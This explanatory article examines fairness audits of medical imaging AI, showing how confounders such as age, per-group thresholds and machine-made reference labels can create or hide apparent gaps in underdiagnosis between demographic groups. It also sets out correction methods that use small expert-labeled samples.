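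Chance alone does not explain the gaps by race and sex. Lotfinia and colleagues recalculated the 2021 result for four groups defined by race and sex together in MIMIC-CXR. The underdiagnosis rate differed by 12.2 points between the highest and lowest groups. Chance would produce a gap of about 3.6 points in groups of that size, after allowing for repeated images of the same patients.

### Were the patients comparable?

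A confounder is a factor that differs between groups and also affects the error rate, so it can create a gap that looks like an effect of group membership. In the other letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) argued that auditors must account for confounders before attributing a gap to group membership.

Age is an obvious possible explanation for the gaps between groups. Bernhardt and colleagues reported that in CheXpert, 7% of White women over 40 had the "No Finding" label, compared with 15% of those under 40. For Black women, the figures were 9% and 21%. The kind of disease could matter too. In the 2021 audit, patients the models missed were more likely than other patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have a pleural effusion. If a group's sick patients have more lesions and fewer effusions, a model will probably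 miss more of them whatever their race or sex.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, tested how much such differences matter. They trained networks on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and set each threshold to give a false positive rate of 20% over all patients. In MIMIC-CXR, the false positive rate for "No Finding", which is the underdiagnosis rate, was 25% for Black patients and 17% for Asian patients. Black patients were also younger on average than White and Asian patients, by 2 to 5 years in MIMIC-CXR and 5 to 8 years in CheXpert.

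The researchers then built new test sets by drawing images at random, with repeats, so that the racial groups were balanced in size and matched in age and disease rates. On these sets, the underdiagnosis rate was close to 20% in every group. Changing the ratio of sick to healthy patients cannot produce this result, because the underdiagnosis rate is calculated only from sick patients. The gap must have shrunk because the sick patients were now similar across groups in age, and perhaps in the diseases they had.

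This is good evidence that much of the racial gap in MIMIC-CXR was really an age gap. The CheXpert result adds little, because the original gap there was only 3 points, and Lotfinia and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce about 2.

Resampling did not remove the gap for pleural effusion: the models still had lower sensitivity and a lower false positive rate for Black patients in both datasets, and a lower AUROC in CheXpert. Resampling also relies on the recorded disease rates being correct. If reports omit disease more often for Black patients, matching the groups on recorded disease does not correct the omission.

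Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the dataset used to train the other. The gaps between subgroups were much the same, which suggested to them that the mix of test patients caused the gaps, rather than bias in the model. This is weaker evidence than the resampling because rule-based software labeled both datasets from radiology reports, and a labeling error common to both would affect both models in the same way.

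### What opposite errors show

Random mistakes would raise a group's rates of both underdiagnosis and false alarms (healthy patients whom the model called sick). Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found instead that groups with a higher underdiagnosis rate usually had a lower false alarm rate. They argued that only selective underdiagnosis fits this pattern.

The pattern makes random error an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that the model learned something false about these groups. Bernhardt and colleagues noted that differences in age and disease rates can also raise one kind of error while lowering the other. An invented example shows how this can happen even when the labels are correct.

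Suppose that 60% of young patients and 25% of old patients are healthy, which is close to the recorded "No Finding" shares for the youngest and oldest adults in MIMIC-CXR. The images separate sick from healthy patients equally well at both ages, with an AUROC of 0.92. A model can predict a patient's age from the image, and it outputs the correct probability that the patient is healthy. It classifies the patient as healthy if this probability is at least 0.5.

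Before the model takes the disease signs in the image into account, the odds that a patient is healthy are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for the young and 0.25/0.75 = 1/3 for the old. The model multiplies these odds by the strength of the evidence in the image and calls the patient healthy if the result is at least 1. A young patient therefore needs evidence of only 1/1.5 = 0.67, so the image can even point slightly toward disease. An old patient needs evidence of 3, which means an image three times as likely to come from a healthy person as from a sick one. With bell-shaped scores, the results are:

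| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients called healthy | 21% | 6% |
| Healthy patients called sick | 11% | 33% |
| Share of patients called healthy who are sick | 14% | 21% |

This model makes the best possible predictions from correct labels, yet its errors have the pattern that the audit treated as a sign of selective underdiagnosis. The last row also matches the audit, in which Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the share of patients called healthy who were actually sick was lower for women than for men, and lower for younger patients than for older ones.

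In the example, the model still harms young patients, since it is more than three times as likely to miss a sick young patient as a sick old one. Relabeling the data would not help, because the labels were already correct.

### Did the models learn doctors' bias?

Earlier research had found that doctors underdiagnose some of the same groups. For example, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease, goes undiagnosed more often in Black patients than in non-Hispanic White patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues noted that their labels came from clinical records and might therefore contain the same bias. They were concerned that the models might also miss patients whom doctors had diagnosed correctly.

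Bernhardt and colleagues replied that the experiment could not show this because it split each dataset at random, which gave the test labels the same biases as the training labels. A model that had learned to call certain sick patients healthy could match the test labels and show no gap, while a fair model that recognized those patients as sick would appear to make mistakes. Interpreting the gaps as underdiagnosis requires assuming that the test labels are right. But then the training labels are right too, and the model could not have learned the bias from them.

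The objection applies fully if the labels consistently miss one kind of case in a group. It is weaker if they miss sick patients at random, because a model that has learned to score the whole group lower will also miss some patients whose disease the labels recorded. The 2021 data cannot show which kind of error the labels contained.

Bernhardt and colleagues distinguish between causes of bias because different causes need different remedies. Resampling the data or adjusting thresholds can correct for differences in age and disease rates. If the labels are wrong more often in one group, Bernhardt and colleagues consider new labels the most effective remedy and perhaps the only one. Later training methods that use a small expert-labeled set, such as Tjandra and Wiens's, suggest that developers may not have to relabel everything.

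Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a joint reply to the two letters in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. They had already acknowledged in their original article that the labels were not an unbiased standard. They had also predicted that the results would hold for other algorithms, because the gaps probably came from the data. Later evidence supports that prediction but does not settle whether the problem in the data is the labels or the mix of patients.

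### Ranking or threshold?

Error rates can differ between groups because the model ranks patients less accurately in one group or because its scores for that group are shifted. A new threshold can correct only shifted scores.

The networks of Glocker and colleagues had similar AUROCs across racial groups but different error rates. Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether this was true of chest X-ray models in general. They used nine public encoders, which are networks that convert an image into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output for each of 13 findings, giving 117 models. "No Finding" was not one of the 13, so a false positive here means that a model flagged a finding that was absent.

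When they pooled the test patients from all hospitals, the racial gap in AUROC was significant in 40 models. All the Hispanic patients in the test data came from Boston, however, and most of the Asian patients came from Stanford, so a comparison of races was partly a comparison of hospitals. Within each hospital, the results were:

| Gap between racial groups | Boston (MIMIC-CXR) | Stanford (CheXpert) |
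|---|---|---|
| **AUROC** | | |
| Models with a significant gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median gap | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median gap expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Median gap needed for significance | 0.082 | 0.065 |
| **False positive rate** | | |
| Models with a significant gap | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap | 0.118 | 0.059 |
| Median gap expected by chance | 0.038 | 0.029 |

These results are strong evidence of gaps in the false positive rate, but only moderate evidence that the models rank all groups equally well. In Boston, a racial gap in AUROC had to reach about 0.08 to be significant. Lotfinia and colleagues added random noise to the smallest group's scores to measure how often their test would miss a real gap. The test detected the gap 25% of the time when its median size was 0.042, and 64% of the time when it was 0.078.

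No racial gap in sensitivity was significant at either hospital, but such gaps are harder to detect than gaps in false positive rate because patients with a given finding are usually far fewer than patients without it. The pattern across groups still suggests that the scores are shifted. In Boston, the racial group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, compared with about 29 expected if the two were unrelated. Among patients under 40, the median false positive rate was 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients, and the median sensitivity was 50% and 70%, respectively. The models tended to give Hispanic patients lower scores, whether or not they had the finding.

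Age does not fully explain these gaps. When the researchers compared racial groups within the same hospital, age band and camera view, the gap in false positive rates was still significant in 88 models. This may be consistent with the resampling result for "No Finding", because the racial gap for pleural effusion also remained after resampling.

The choice of encoder made little difference. Lotfinia and colleagues trained 22 more encoders, some on racially balanced data and some on reports without demographic terms, and added an untrained one with random settings. Across the 299 additional models built on these encoders, again no racial gap in AUROC was significant within a hospital. The median gap in the false positive rate, averaged over the two hospitals, was 0.096 for racially balanced training data, 0.093 for the random encoder and 0.092 for the public encoders. The gap must therefore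 come from something all the models share. They share the patients and the labels used to train the final classifiers, and the study cannot separate the effects of the two.

The results for sex were similar to those for race. AUROC did not differ significantly between men and women in any model in Boston or Stanford, but the false positive rate did in 93 models in Boston and 55 in Stanford. AUROC did differ significantly between age groups within hospitals, in 64 of the 117 models, so changing the threshold would not be enough. Labelers also make more errors on older patients' reports, which could lower the AUROC measured for those patients.

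### The test labels came from reports too

The reference labels in Lotfinia and colleagues' study have the same weakness as those in the 2021 audit. The label categories include "not mentioned" and "uncertain", which are outputs of a report labeler. The study's CheXpert test set has 29,318 images, far more than the 700 studies that radiologists annotated. Software therefore produced almost all the reference labels for both hospitals with recorded race.

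If the labels record some sick patients as healthy, a model that correctly flags those patients appears to raise false alarms, which could explain part of a gap in false positive rates between groups. Suppose a model flags 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones in every group. If 10% of one group's recorded negatives are actually sick, its measured false positive rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%, compared with 20% in a group with correct labels. Under the same assumptions, Boston's median gap of 12 points would require 20% of one group's recorded negatives to be sick and none of the other's.

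Such a large difference is implausible for pneumothorax, because radiologists routinely write in their reports that it is absent. It is more plausible for atelectasis, which most Boston reports do not mention. Wrong reference labels therefore probably explain some of the gap for some findings, but not all of it across 107 models.

Errors in the training labels are harder to rule out. If the labels for Hispanic patients missed more disease, a model that could identify these patients as Hispanic would give them lower scores, reducing both sensitivity and the false positive rate for the group. This pattern appeared in Boston, but a lower rate of disease among Hispanic patients could also produce it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need expert labels for enough patients in each group.

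### A separate threshold for each group

If a model ranks patients equally well in every group but gives some groups lower scores, developers could set a separate threshold for each group. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold before retraining because none of their changes to the encoders removed the gaps.

In the example of young and old patients, the threshold applies to the probability that a patient is healthy. Three choices give the following error rates:

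| Threshold | Young: sick called healthy | Young: healthy called sick | Old: sick called healthy | Old: healthy called sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 for everyone | 21% | 11% | 6% | 33% |
| 0.60 for young, 0.25 for old | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 0.82 for young, 0.50 for old | 6% | 33% | 6% | 33% |

The second choice makes both kinds of error equal between the groups, but among 1,000 old patients, the model misses 119 of the 750 who are sick instead of 46. The third choice protects young patients as well as old ones and harms nobody who is sick, but it raises false alarms from 69 to 196 per 1,000 young patients. For triage, where a false alarm mainly means that a doctor examines a healthy patient's X-ray sooner than necessary, the third choice may be worth the extra false alarms.

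The example works because the model ranks patients equally well in both groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues explain that if the groups' ROC curves do not cross, no pair of thresholds can make both error rates equal. To equalize them, developers would have to randomly override some of the model's decisions in the better-served group, deliberately worsening its care. They could equalize the underdiagnosis rate alone, but that might create a large gap in false alarm rates.

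Using a separate threshold for each group requires the hospital to know each patient's group, and it depends on accurate labels. If one group's reference labels miss many sick patients, thresholds chosen to equalize error rates on those labels will not equalize the true error rates.

Some of these problems disappear if the threshold depends on how the hospital took the X-ray instead of on the patient's race. In a 2024 study, Lotter set a separate threshold for each camera view. According to figures compiled by Lotfinia and colleagues, the racial gap in sensitivity for any finding in MIMIC-CXR fell from 7.7 to 4.2 points for a model trained on that dataset, and from 7.5 to 5.4 points for a model trained on CheXpert. The gap in false positive rates barely changed for the CheXpert model, from 10.9 to 10.5 points. Part of the racial gap in sensitivity therefore seems to come from differences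 in how hospitals take the images.

### Models trained on reports instead of labels

Some newer vision-language models learn without disease labels, by matching images to their reports. To test for pneumonia, the user gives the model the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and the model calculates which fits the image better. Training without a report labeler should remove any bias that only the labeler introduces, but biases in the reports themselves can remain.

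*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, a vision-language model that had learned from MIMIC-CXR reports, on five datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Radiologists or other physicians had labeled about 45,000 of the test images, so much of the dispute over reference labels does not apply to this study.

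On 666 CheXpert images labeled by radiologists, the model's AUROC for three findings was between 0.92 and 0.94, and its performance was comparable to or better than that of three radiologists. But its gaps in sensitivity by sex, age, race, and race and sex combined were larger than the radiologists'. On MIMIC-CXR, it underdiagnosed women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 most often, which largely matches the 2021 audit.

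In the Spanish data, the researchers examined 48 findings that physicians had labeled. For 31 of them, sensitivity differed by more than 5 points between men and women. For 45, it differed by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Labeling software cannot have caused these gaps, because it produced neither the training data nor the reference labels.

The published margins of error are too small, however. The largest gap between men and women was 24.1 points for multiple nodules, with a 95% interval from 22.5 to 26.0. Only 102 cases had this finding, so if about half were women, the interval should extend almost 20 points on either side. The comparison with radiologists by race is also less certain than it looks, because only about 36 of the 666 CheXpert test images come from Black patients if the test set has the same racial mix as the whole dataset. The findings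 are therefore stronger evidence of a repeated pattern across datasets than of the size of any one gap.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's ability to recognize patients' demographic groups could explain the underdiagnosis. A simple classifier trained on CheXzero's internal representations identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78, while radiologists did little better than chance at identifying race. Glocker and colleagues had already shown that this is weak evidence. In their experiments, a network trained only on ordinary photographs also gave an AUROC of 0.78 for identifying Black patients, as did a network trained to detect disease. A network with random weights reached 0.67. A model's representations can therefore reveal race even if the model has learned nothing about race or disease.

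Training without labels did not consistently make the model fairer. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero, which was trained without labels, with a conventional network trained on them. The two had almost the same AUROC for "No Finding" in MIMIC-CXR. CheXzero had smaller fairness gaps on MIMIC-CXR test images, but the conventional network generally had smaller gaps on the four datasets from other hospitals.

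Corrections can also stop working when a model moves to a new hospital. In a 2024 study summarized by Lotfinia and colleagues, Yang and other researchers corrected models for X-rays, skin images and eye images until they were fair on data like their training data, but the models were not consistently fair on new datasets. Thresholds may have the same problem, because the median racial gap in false positive rates was about twice as large in Boston as at Stanford.

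## Audits scored against machine-made labels

In most of the chest X-ray audits described above, report-labeling software supplied both the training labels and the reference labels. Such an audit measures how often the model agrees with the software. How closely this matches the model's actual accuracy depends on how accurate the labels are in each group and on whether the model and the software make mistakes on the same patients. Wrong reference labels can make a fair model look biased or hide a real bias.

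### How wrong labels can invent a gap

If the model's errors are independent of the labeler's errors, given the patient's true condition, then the model is equally likely to flag sick patients the labeler found and sick patients the labeler missed. Its chance of flagging a healthy patient doesn't depend on the label either.

An auditor calculates sensitivity as the share of reference positives (patients with a positive reference label) whom the model flags. Let q be the share of reference positives who are truly sick. The model flags these patients at its true sensitivity and the others, who are healthy, at its true false positive rate. Therefore

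measured sensitivity = q × sensitivity + (1 − q) × false positive rate.

The value of q depends on the disease rate p, the labeler's own sensitivity Se and its specificity Sp, which is the share of patients without the disease whom it labels negative:

q = p × Se / (p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)).

In the following invented example, the model has 85% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate in both groups, but the labeler is less accurate in group B.

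| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 200 | 200 |
| Healthy patients | 800 | 800 |
| Labeler's sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Labeler's specificity | 98% | 90% |
| Sick patients with a positive label | 180 | 140 |
| Healthy patients with a positive label | 16 | 80 |
| q | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Measured sensitivity | 79% | 58% |
| True sensitivity | 85% | 85% |

The model appears to miss twice the share of sick patients in group B as in group A. Its measured false positive rate is also higher in group B (16% versus 12%) because more of that group's reference negatives are actually sick.

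Most of the gap in sensitivity comes from the 80 healthy patients in group B whom the labeler marked as sick. If the labeler's specificity in group B were 98%, as in group A, measured sensitivity would be 77%, even though the labeler would still miss 30% of the sick patients. At 100% specificity, q would be 1 and measured sensitivity would be correct. Chest X-ray labelers often fall short of this because they mark some findings as positive when the report rules them out.

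An audit can measure different sensitivities for two groups even when the labeler is equally accurate in both. If the labeler has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% in both groups, but 30% of old patients and 5% of young patients are sick, the same model's measured sensitivity is 76% for the old and 46% for the young. Auditors usually treat sensitivity as independent of how common a disease is. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) used simulations to show that measured sensitivity can change with disease rates when the reference labels contain errors. Comparisons between age groups are especially vulnerable to this problem because disease rates differ so much by age.

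### How wrong labels can hide a gap

The independence assumption is doubtful when the model learned from the same labeler. Suppose the labeler always misses a kind of pneumonia that is common in group B, and the model has learned to classify it as healthy. Each group again has 200 sick and 800 healthy patients. Group A's labels are correct, and the model flags 180 of the group's sick patients. In group B, the labels miss 60 sick patients, and the model misses the same 60 plus 14 of the other 140.

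The auditor counts 126 flagged patients among 140 reference positives in group B and reports a sensitivity of 90%, the same as in group A. But 200 patients in group B have the disease, so the true sensitivity is 63%. If the model flags 10% of healthy patients in both groups, the measured false positive rate is 10% in group A and 9% in group B, which makes the model look slightly better in group B. The recorded disease rate is lower in group B, 14% compared with 20% in group A, but an auditor could easily mistake this for a real difference in disease.

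Partly shared errors hide part of a gap. If the labels contain no false positives, then

measured sensitivity = s + r × √(s(1 − s)(1 − t)/t),

where s is the model's true sensitivity, t is the labeler's, and r is the correlation, among sick patients, between being flagged by the model and having a positive label. A constructed example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* has s = 0.8, t = 0.5 and r = 0.4, which gives a measured sensitivity of 96%. With independent errors, r is 0 and the measured figure is the true 80%. In the pneumonia example, r is about 0.85. An auditor cannot calculate r without knowing who is truly sick.

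Shared errors can make a useless model look good. Foody simulated a classifier no better than a coin toss and scored it against labels with a 30% error rate, where the errors overlapped with the classifier's. In a simplified example with 500 sick and 500 healthy patients, the classifier flags 250 of each. If every wrong label matches a mistake by the classifier, the labels mark 150 of the missed sick patients as healthy and 150 of the flagged healthy patients as sick. The classifier's measured sensitivity is then 80% and its measured false positive rate is 20%.

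An audit that finds no gap is therefore ambiguous. *KAISEN* (2026), a study that tests audit methods on synthetic data, distinguishes three explanations: the model treats the groups alike, the audit examined the wrong features, or the subgroup was too small to show a difference. A fourth possible explanation is that the reference labels contain the same errors as the model's output.

Chest X-ray audits probably contain both kinds of label error. When the labeler misreads a statement that a finding is absent, the model is unlikely to make the same mistake, because it never sees the radiologist's wording. When a radiologist leaves out a finding because it is faint, the model may miss it for the same reason. The first kind of error tends to lower measured sensitivity and the second to raise it, so an auditor who knows only that the labels are imperfect cannot tell whether the true gap is larger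 or smaller than the measured one. This is why the dispute over the 2021 underdiagnosis audit focused so heavily on its reference labels.

### Breast MRI scored against two references

Measuring the effect of the reference requires an expert label and a machine-made label for the same patient. The best evidence of this kind comes from segmentation, in which software outlines a structure in an image. Researchers score an outline with the Dice coefficient,

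Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) inside both outlines, FP the number only in the model's outline and FN the number only in the reference outline. If the outlines share 800 voxels, the model adds 100 and it leaves out 200, the Dice score is 1,600/1,900 = 0.84. Identical outlines score 1.

Parikh and colleagues (2025) used MRI scans from 1,506 breast cancer patients. Sixteen radiologists had outlined the tumors, and a network trained on other data had produced a second outline of each. The machine-made outlines were worse for younger patients. They reached a Dice score above 0.8 about 70% as often in patients aged 40 or under as in those aged 55 or over, although age explained 1% of the variation in the Dice scores.

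The researchers then trained their own networks on 349 patients from each of three age groups, so that no group was underrepresented:

| Training outlines | Reference | Youngest | Middle | Oldest | Gap, oldest minus youngest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 0.730 | 0.733 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Expert | Machine | 0.694 | 0.710 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Expert, some of the youngest group's replaced by machine outlines | Expert | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.774 | 0.042 |
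| Expert, some of the oldest group's replaced by machine outlines | Expert | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.057 |
| Expert, equal numbers of easy and hard cases per group | Expert | 0.732 | 0.731 | 0.768 | 0.036 |
| Machine | Expert | 0.680 | 0.713 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

The first two rows give scores for the same predictions. Scoring them against the machine-made outlines made the age gap 40% larger and lowered the average score from 0.745 to 0.718. Largely independent errors would produce both changes. The last row shows the 66% wider gap mentioned earlier. Training on machine-made outlines lowered the youngest group's score by 0.051 and the oldest group's by 0.025.

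Parikh and colleagues regard the three middle experiments as null results. They conclude that neither sensitivity to label quality nor the number of hard cases explains the original gap, and that tumors in younger women are harder to outline. Those tumors were 66% larger by volume on average and varied more.

The two replacement experiments are weak evidence for this conclusion. The researchers replaced an outline only if two experts had approved the machine's version and its Dice score against the expert outline was at least 0.80. The replacements therefore changed little, so the experiments provide almost no evidence about the effect of bad labels. When the researchers replaced the oldest group's outlines, the gap also rose to 0.057. They describe this as stable, although the rise is as large as the one they attribute to the biased reference.

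Chance could account for some of these differences. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the margin of error for a single gap is about 0.03. The comparison between two references is more precise because the patients and predictions are identical, but the study gives no confidence interval for the change. The study is good evidence that the choice of reference affects the measured gap, but weaker evidence of the size of that effect.

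The study also didn't score the model trained on machine-made outlines against machine-made outlines, which is the usual arrangement for chest X-rays.

### Spine MRI and the model that matched its reference

*False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) examined a case in which the model and the reference had more in common. It used 1,255 neck MRI exams from Duke University. About 40% had expert outlines of the vertebrae and discs, drafted by a researcher without medical training and revised by a radiologist. The dataset's creators had trained a network on these and used it to outline the rest, without human review.

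The researchers trained a model on 318 expert and 480 machine-made outlines. Each exam had only one kind of outline, so they trained a second network on expert outlines alone and used its output as a machine-made reference for 76 test exams that also had expert outlines. They then scored the same predictions against both references:

| | Expert reference | Machine reference |
|---|---|---|
| Average Dice score | 0.897 | 0.973 |
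| Standard deviation within groups | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| Difference in median Dice between best and worst age group | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Significant tests by sex, race and age | 0 of 63 | 11 of 63 |

The machine reference raised the average score by nearly eight points because the model and the network that made the reference were trained on many of the same expert outlines. Their outlines matched each other more closely than either matched the experts'. Anyone who used such a reference would overestimate the model's accuracy, whether or not they compared groups.

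All 11 significant tests concerned age. Juni and colleagues call this false confidence, arguing that the scores varied so little against the machine reference that a negligible age difference became statistically significant. The reduced variation doesn't fully explain the result, because the age difference also shrank about fourfold, and the test for age groups uses only the rank order of the scores, which uniform shrinkage doesn't change. Scoring against the machine reference must also have put the exams in an order that followed age more closely.

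The higher average score is a stronger finding than the change from 0 to 11 significant tests, which also exaggerates the difference between the two references. The 11 tests are variations on a single comparison, with different age groupings and related measures. For the main one, the published test statistics correspond to p-values of about 0.03 with the expert reference and 0.003 with the machine reference. Both are below the 5% limit, but only the machine-reference result stays below it after correction for 63 tests. When the researchers scored the model on all 228 test exams against the dataset's own mixture of expert and machine-made outlines, no test was significant.

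It also suggests comparing a model's scores against machine-made labels and expert labels. If the model scores much higher against the machine-made labels, as it did here, its errors probably overlap with the errors in those labels. If it scores lower, as in the breast MRI study, the errors are probably more independent.

### A gap that grows and then disappears

In a 2026 study of face outlines, Parikh and colleagues produced both effects in one experiment by shrinking the outlines for some of the women and none of the men. They measured overlap by IoU, the area two outlines share divided by the area they cover together, and compared the IoU gap between men and women on the altered outlines with the gap on the correct ones.

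| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Gap against altered outlines | Gap against correct outlines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10 points | 17.0 points |
| 100% | 3 points | 21.0 points |

When half of the women's outlines were too small, the model could not predict which ones, so it disagreed with many of them, and scoring the model against the altered labels doubled the measured gap. When all of them were too small, the model learned to draw women's outlines too small and matched the labels. An audit against those labels would have found the model almost fair, although it performed worst in this case.

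Biased reference labels can also make a successful correction look like a failure. With half of the women's outlines shrunk, the correction described earlier nearly closed the true gap, but the gap measured against the altered outlines rose from 11.5 to 12.0 points. A developer who relied on that audit would have kept the worse model.

### Correcting the figures with known error rates

An auditor who knows the labeler's error rates in each group can reverse the formula for measured sensitivity. One such correction is

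sensitivity = (Sp × F − M) / (R − (1 − Sp) × N),

where N is the number of patients in the group, F the number the model flags, R the number of reference positives and M the number of flagged patients whose reference label is negative. For group B in the first example, it gives (0.90 × 250 − 123) / (220 − 0.10 × 1,000) = 102/120 = 85%, which is correct.

Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) tested this correction on simulated data in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*. It worked well when the test and the reference made independent errors. When fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients had the disease, it sometimes gave impossible results above 100% or below 0%. Many chest X-ray findings occur in fewer than 10% of patients. The correction also failed when the test and the reference tended to make the same mistakes. In the pneumonia example,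 where the labels contain no false positives, it leaves group B's incorrect figure of 90% unchanged.

The corrected sensitivity also depends strongly on the assumed error rates. If the auditor assumed the labeler's specificity in group B was 93% instead of 90%, the corrected sensitivity would be 73% instead of 85%. Estimating a specificity of 90% to within three points takes about 380 healthy patients from that group with expert labels, so the correction still requires experts.

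### A small expert-labeled test set

The most direct solution is to have experts label part of the test data. Balancing that part by group gives much more precise estimates for small groups. If group B makes up 10% of patients and 20% of group B is sick, a random sample of 1,000 patients contains about 20 sick patients from group B, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points for a sensitivity of 85%. If the auditor instead selects 500 patients from each group, group B has about 100 sick patients and the margin falls to 7 points. To report a figure for all patients, the auditor has to weight each group by its real share.

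The machine-made labels can help choose whom the experts examine, as long as the sample includes patients with negative labels. Checking only the positives would reveal the labeler's false alarms but none of the patients it missed. Suppose that a hospital has 10,000 group B patients like those in the pneumonia example, of whom 1,400 have a positive label and 8,600 a negative one. Experts examine 200 of the first kind and 400 of the second:

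1. All 200 patients with a positive label turn out to be sick, and the model flags 180 of them. Each represents 7 patients (1,400/200), so the estimate is 1,260 flagged patients among 1,400 sick ones.
2. Of the 400 patients with a negative label, 28 turn out to be sick, and the model flags none of them. Each represents 21.5 patients (8,600/400), which adds about 600 sick patients.
3. The estimated sensitivity is 1,260/2,000, or 63%.

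The margin of error is about seven points, mostly because the estimate of missed patients depends on only 28 cases. Even so, 600 expert labels are enough to show that the original audit's 90% was wrong.

Expert labels have errors too. Foody cites disagreement of up to 25% between experts in some medical research. Experts who label from the same X-ray may also overlook the faint findings that the model misses, so the experts and the model can still share some errors. A reference that doesn't depend on the X-ray, such as a CT scan or a biopsy, avoids this problem but is available only for patients whose doctors ordered one.

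Petersen and colleagues point out that researchers cannot tell from recorded diagnoses alone whether a difference between groups comes from biased labels or a real difference in disease. They suggest that researchers can sometimes assess label bias by comparing the labels with other health outcomes. For example, if patients labeled healthy returned with pneumonia more often in group B than in group A, the labels would probably be missing more disease in group B. This comparison assumes that patients in both groups are equally likely to return to the same hospital.

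### Getting more from each expert label

Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, combine a small expert-labeled sample with a large number of unlabeled patients. Their method estimates the model's sensitivity in each group as follows:

1. Experts label a random sample of patients.
2. In each group, a regression on this sample predicts the expert label from the model's score, its decision (flagged or not) and other recorded information, such as age.
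3. The regression gives every unlabeled patient in the group an estimated probability of disease.
4. The estimated sensitivity is the sum of these probabilities over flagged patients, divided by their sum over all patients.

Suppose the model flags 250 of a group's 1,000 unlabeled patients. If the estimated probabilities of disease average 0.68 for these patients and 0.04 for the other 750, about 170 of the flagged patients and 30 of the others are sick. The model therefore catches about 170 of 200 sick patients, a sensitivity of 85%.

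Even if the regression has the wrong shape, the result is unbiased in large samples. Because the regression includes the model's decision, its probabilities add up to the number of sick patients the experts found, both among flagged patients and among the others. An earlier method lacks this safeguard and assumes a particular curve between score and risk. In one simulation where the curve was wrong, that method greatly underestimated the gap in sensitivity. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap about 70% of the time with 400 expert labels and less than 40% of the time with 1,000, because more labels made the intervals narrower but left them centered on the wrong value.

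Gao and Gronsbell audited a public chest X-ray model that detects an enlarged heart. They used one CheXpert image per patient, 500 with radiologists' labels and 64,740 without. Compared with using the 500 labels alone, their method reduced the variance of the estimated sensitivity gap between men and women by 61%, equivalent to having about 1,280 expert labels. It reduced the variance for the false positive rate gap by about half. They found a possible difference between the sexes in sensitivity but none in the false positive rate. They also audited a model that identifies depression from hospital records, using 872 labeled and 28,766 unlabeled patients. The variance fell by at least 43%, and sensitivity and the false positive rate did not differ significantly between White and non-White patients.

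The method requires experts to label a random sample of all patients, or a random sample within each group. A sample that over-represents disease, like the hand-checked Boston reports, would need further adjustment. The method also needs enough labels in each group. In a simulation with 100 labels, about 40 of them in the smaller group, its confidence intervals were too narrow, as were those of the other methods. The method compares two groups at a time, and any errors in the experts' labels carry over into its results.

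In principle, auditors could add the report labeler's output to the other recorded information in the regression, using the machine-made labels as evidence about each patient rather than as the truth. Gao and Gronsbell did not test this.

### Searching for label errors without experts

Confident learning, which looks for labels that a model confidently contradicts, needs no expert labels at all. In their 2026 study, Parikh and colleagues adapted it to outlines:

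1. They divided the images into five parts and predicted the outlines in each part with a network trained on the other four, so that no network judged labels it had learned from.
2. For each class, they calculated a cut-off: the average probability that the networks gave the class among pixels with that label. In one test, it was 0.90 for face and 0.96 for background.
3. They counted a pixel as a probable label error if the networks contradicted its label with a probability above the cut-off.
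4. For each image, they divided the number of probable errors by the area covered by either outline, then averaged the result within each group.

The audit also recorded whether the labeled outlines were too large or too small. When a quarter of the women's outlines were shrunk, the estimated error rate was 9.3% for women and about 3% for men, and the method correctly identified the labeled outlines as too small.

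The method fails in the same cases as an ordinary audit because the signal fades once the model has learned the errors. The estimated error rate over both groups was 2.1% when no outlines were altered, 7.6% when half of the women's were, and 3.1% when all of the women's were. In that last case, comparing the networks' predictions with correct outlines made the corruption obvious, with rates of 18.4% for women and 2.2% for men.

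The method also struggled with small errors and with errors in both groups. In microscope images of cells, one style of annotation drew outlines about 4% larger than the other. The estimated error rate for the affected group was 10.2% when none of its outlines were the larger kind and 10.0% when all of them were. In another test on faces, the researchers altered 85% of the women's outlines and 65% of the men's to imitate several careless annotators working on both groups. The estimated error rates for men and women were almost equal, although the true gap in the model's performance was 8.9 points.

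A high error rate estimated by confident learning doesn't prove that a group's labels are wrong, because a model also contradicts correct labels more often when the group's images are harder to classify. The method is therefore best suited to choosing which group's labels experts should check first. Parikh and colleagues recommend that experts confirm which group has the cleaner labels before developers use that group to correct the others.
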